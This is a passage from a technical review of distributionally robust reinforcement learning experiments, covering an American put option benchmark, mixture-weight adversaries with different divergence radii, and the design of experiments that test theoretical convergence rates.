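The second experiment uses an American put option, which lets its holder sell an asset for 100 at any step of an episode lasting up to 10 steps. The price starts between 95 and 105, and each step multiplies it by 1.02 or 0.98. Exercising the option at price s pays max{0, 100 − s} and ends the episode, while holding it pays nothing and leads to the next price. Liu and Xu train with a 0.5 probability that the price rises and test with probabilities from 0.15 to 0.85.

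The robust policies' rewards vary less across these environments. DR-LSVI-UCB earns more than LSVI-UCB when the price is much more likely to rise than in training, which hurts someone who profits from a low price. An earlier experiment in *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared ordinary Q-learning with a robust version, using the same price changes over five steps, and the ordinary learner did best when the probability of a rise was 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5.

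For example, exercising the option at a price of 98 pays 2. Waiting one step and then exercising pays 0.04 after a rise and 3.96 after a fall, which also averages 2 in training. An adversary with ρ = 0.1 can move probability from the lower price to the exit state and reduce the value of waiting to 1.60, so a robust agent exercises immediately. This is the better choice if the probability of a rise turns out to be 0.85, since waiting is then worth only 0.63, but the agent forgoes 1.37 if the probability is 0.15, since waiting is then worth 3.37.

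This is a fairer test of robustness than the five-state problem, because the shift affects every price change and a uniform uncertainty level makes sense. It is a poorer test of the theory. Besides the interpolation error in the hand-built price features, the feature for exercising is the payoff itself, which can reach about 21, far above the theorems' limit of 1 for features and rewards. (Liu and Xu's printed definition also assigns the payoff feature to holding the option. Gu and colleagues print the version that fits the rewards.)

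Gu and colleagues train DR-RPO on this problem for 100 episodes. It is more robust than LSVI-UCB and the random reference policy, and matches DR-LSVI-UCB when the shift is large.

### A version with known mixture components

Liu and Xu adapt the five-state problem again for their linear mixture model, in which the adversary changes the weights on known distributions. They change the first-step weights to (q, 1 − q, 0) and compare the average reward of two robust algorithms over 100 episodes with that of versions that set ρ = 0. They test two radii for each divergence: 0.35 and 0.7 for TV, 5 and 10 for KL, and 10 and 20 for chi-square.

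These radii allow adversaries of different strengths, so comparing the resulting rewards can't show which divergence is best. Even with the smaller KL radius, the adversary can put all the weight on any component whose nominal weight is at least e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. With a TV radius of 0.35, it can do so only if the component's nominal weight is at least 65%.

### What an experiment on the rates would need

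*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies robust problems without linear features, so it is only a partial guide to experiments with them. It fits a straight line to its results on logarithmic scales. In a problem with 20 states and 30 actions, the slope is very close to the −1/2 its theory predicts, even though the uncertainty size in that test violates one of the theory's assumptions. Many estimates based on averages improve at this rate, so the slope alone can't show which assumptions matter or how the error depends on the size of the problem.

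A test for online linear learning should measure robust suboptimality directly. An experimenter who knows the factors can compute it by backward induction, with d small maximisations per step. Reward in a chosen target environment is a poor substitute. For b = 0.1 and an uncertainty level of 0.5 on the goal factor, starting with all positive signs lowers robust value by only 0.008, but lowers reward in the target environment with q = 1 by 0.21.

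The test also needs families of problems in which d, H and K can vary separately. Running longer on one fixed problem is not enough to reveal a worst-case rate of 1/√K, because once a learner can reliably identify the best actions, it makes few further mistakes and its average suboptimality can fall almost as fast as 1/K. The differences between actions must shrink as K grows, as they do in the chain of hidden signs used to prove the lower bound. That chain violates the feature-coverage condition, so the test should include a second family that satisfies it.

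With coverage and large K, the bounds grow at different rates with d and H. Doubling d multiplies the published DR-LSVI-UCB bound by 4 and the bound from the tighter analysis by 2. At a constant ρ, doubling H multiplies the published DR-LSVI-UCB bound by 4 and We-DRIVE-U's leading term by 2. If the learner ignores late steps, the bound eventually stops growing with H. Slower growth in an experiment would not refute an upper bound, but growth at the predicted rate on hard instances would suggest that the bound is tight. Tuning β separately for each problem could hide the dependence on d and H, so it is better to choose the constant in β once and then scale β as the theorem prescribes.

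Two comparisons would test the role of the assumptions. Under feature coverage, a greedy learner with no bonus should achieve the same rate as the optimistic one. No algorithm should succeed in both of the instances that produce identical training data, however many episodes it plays.
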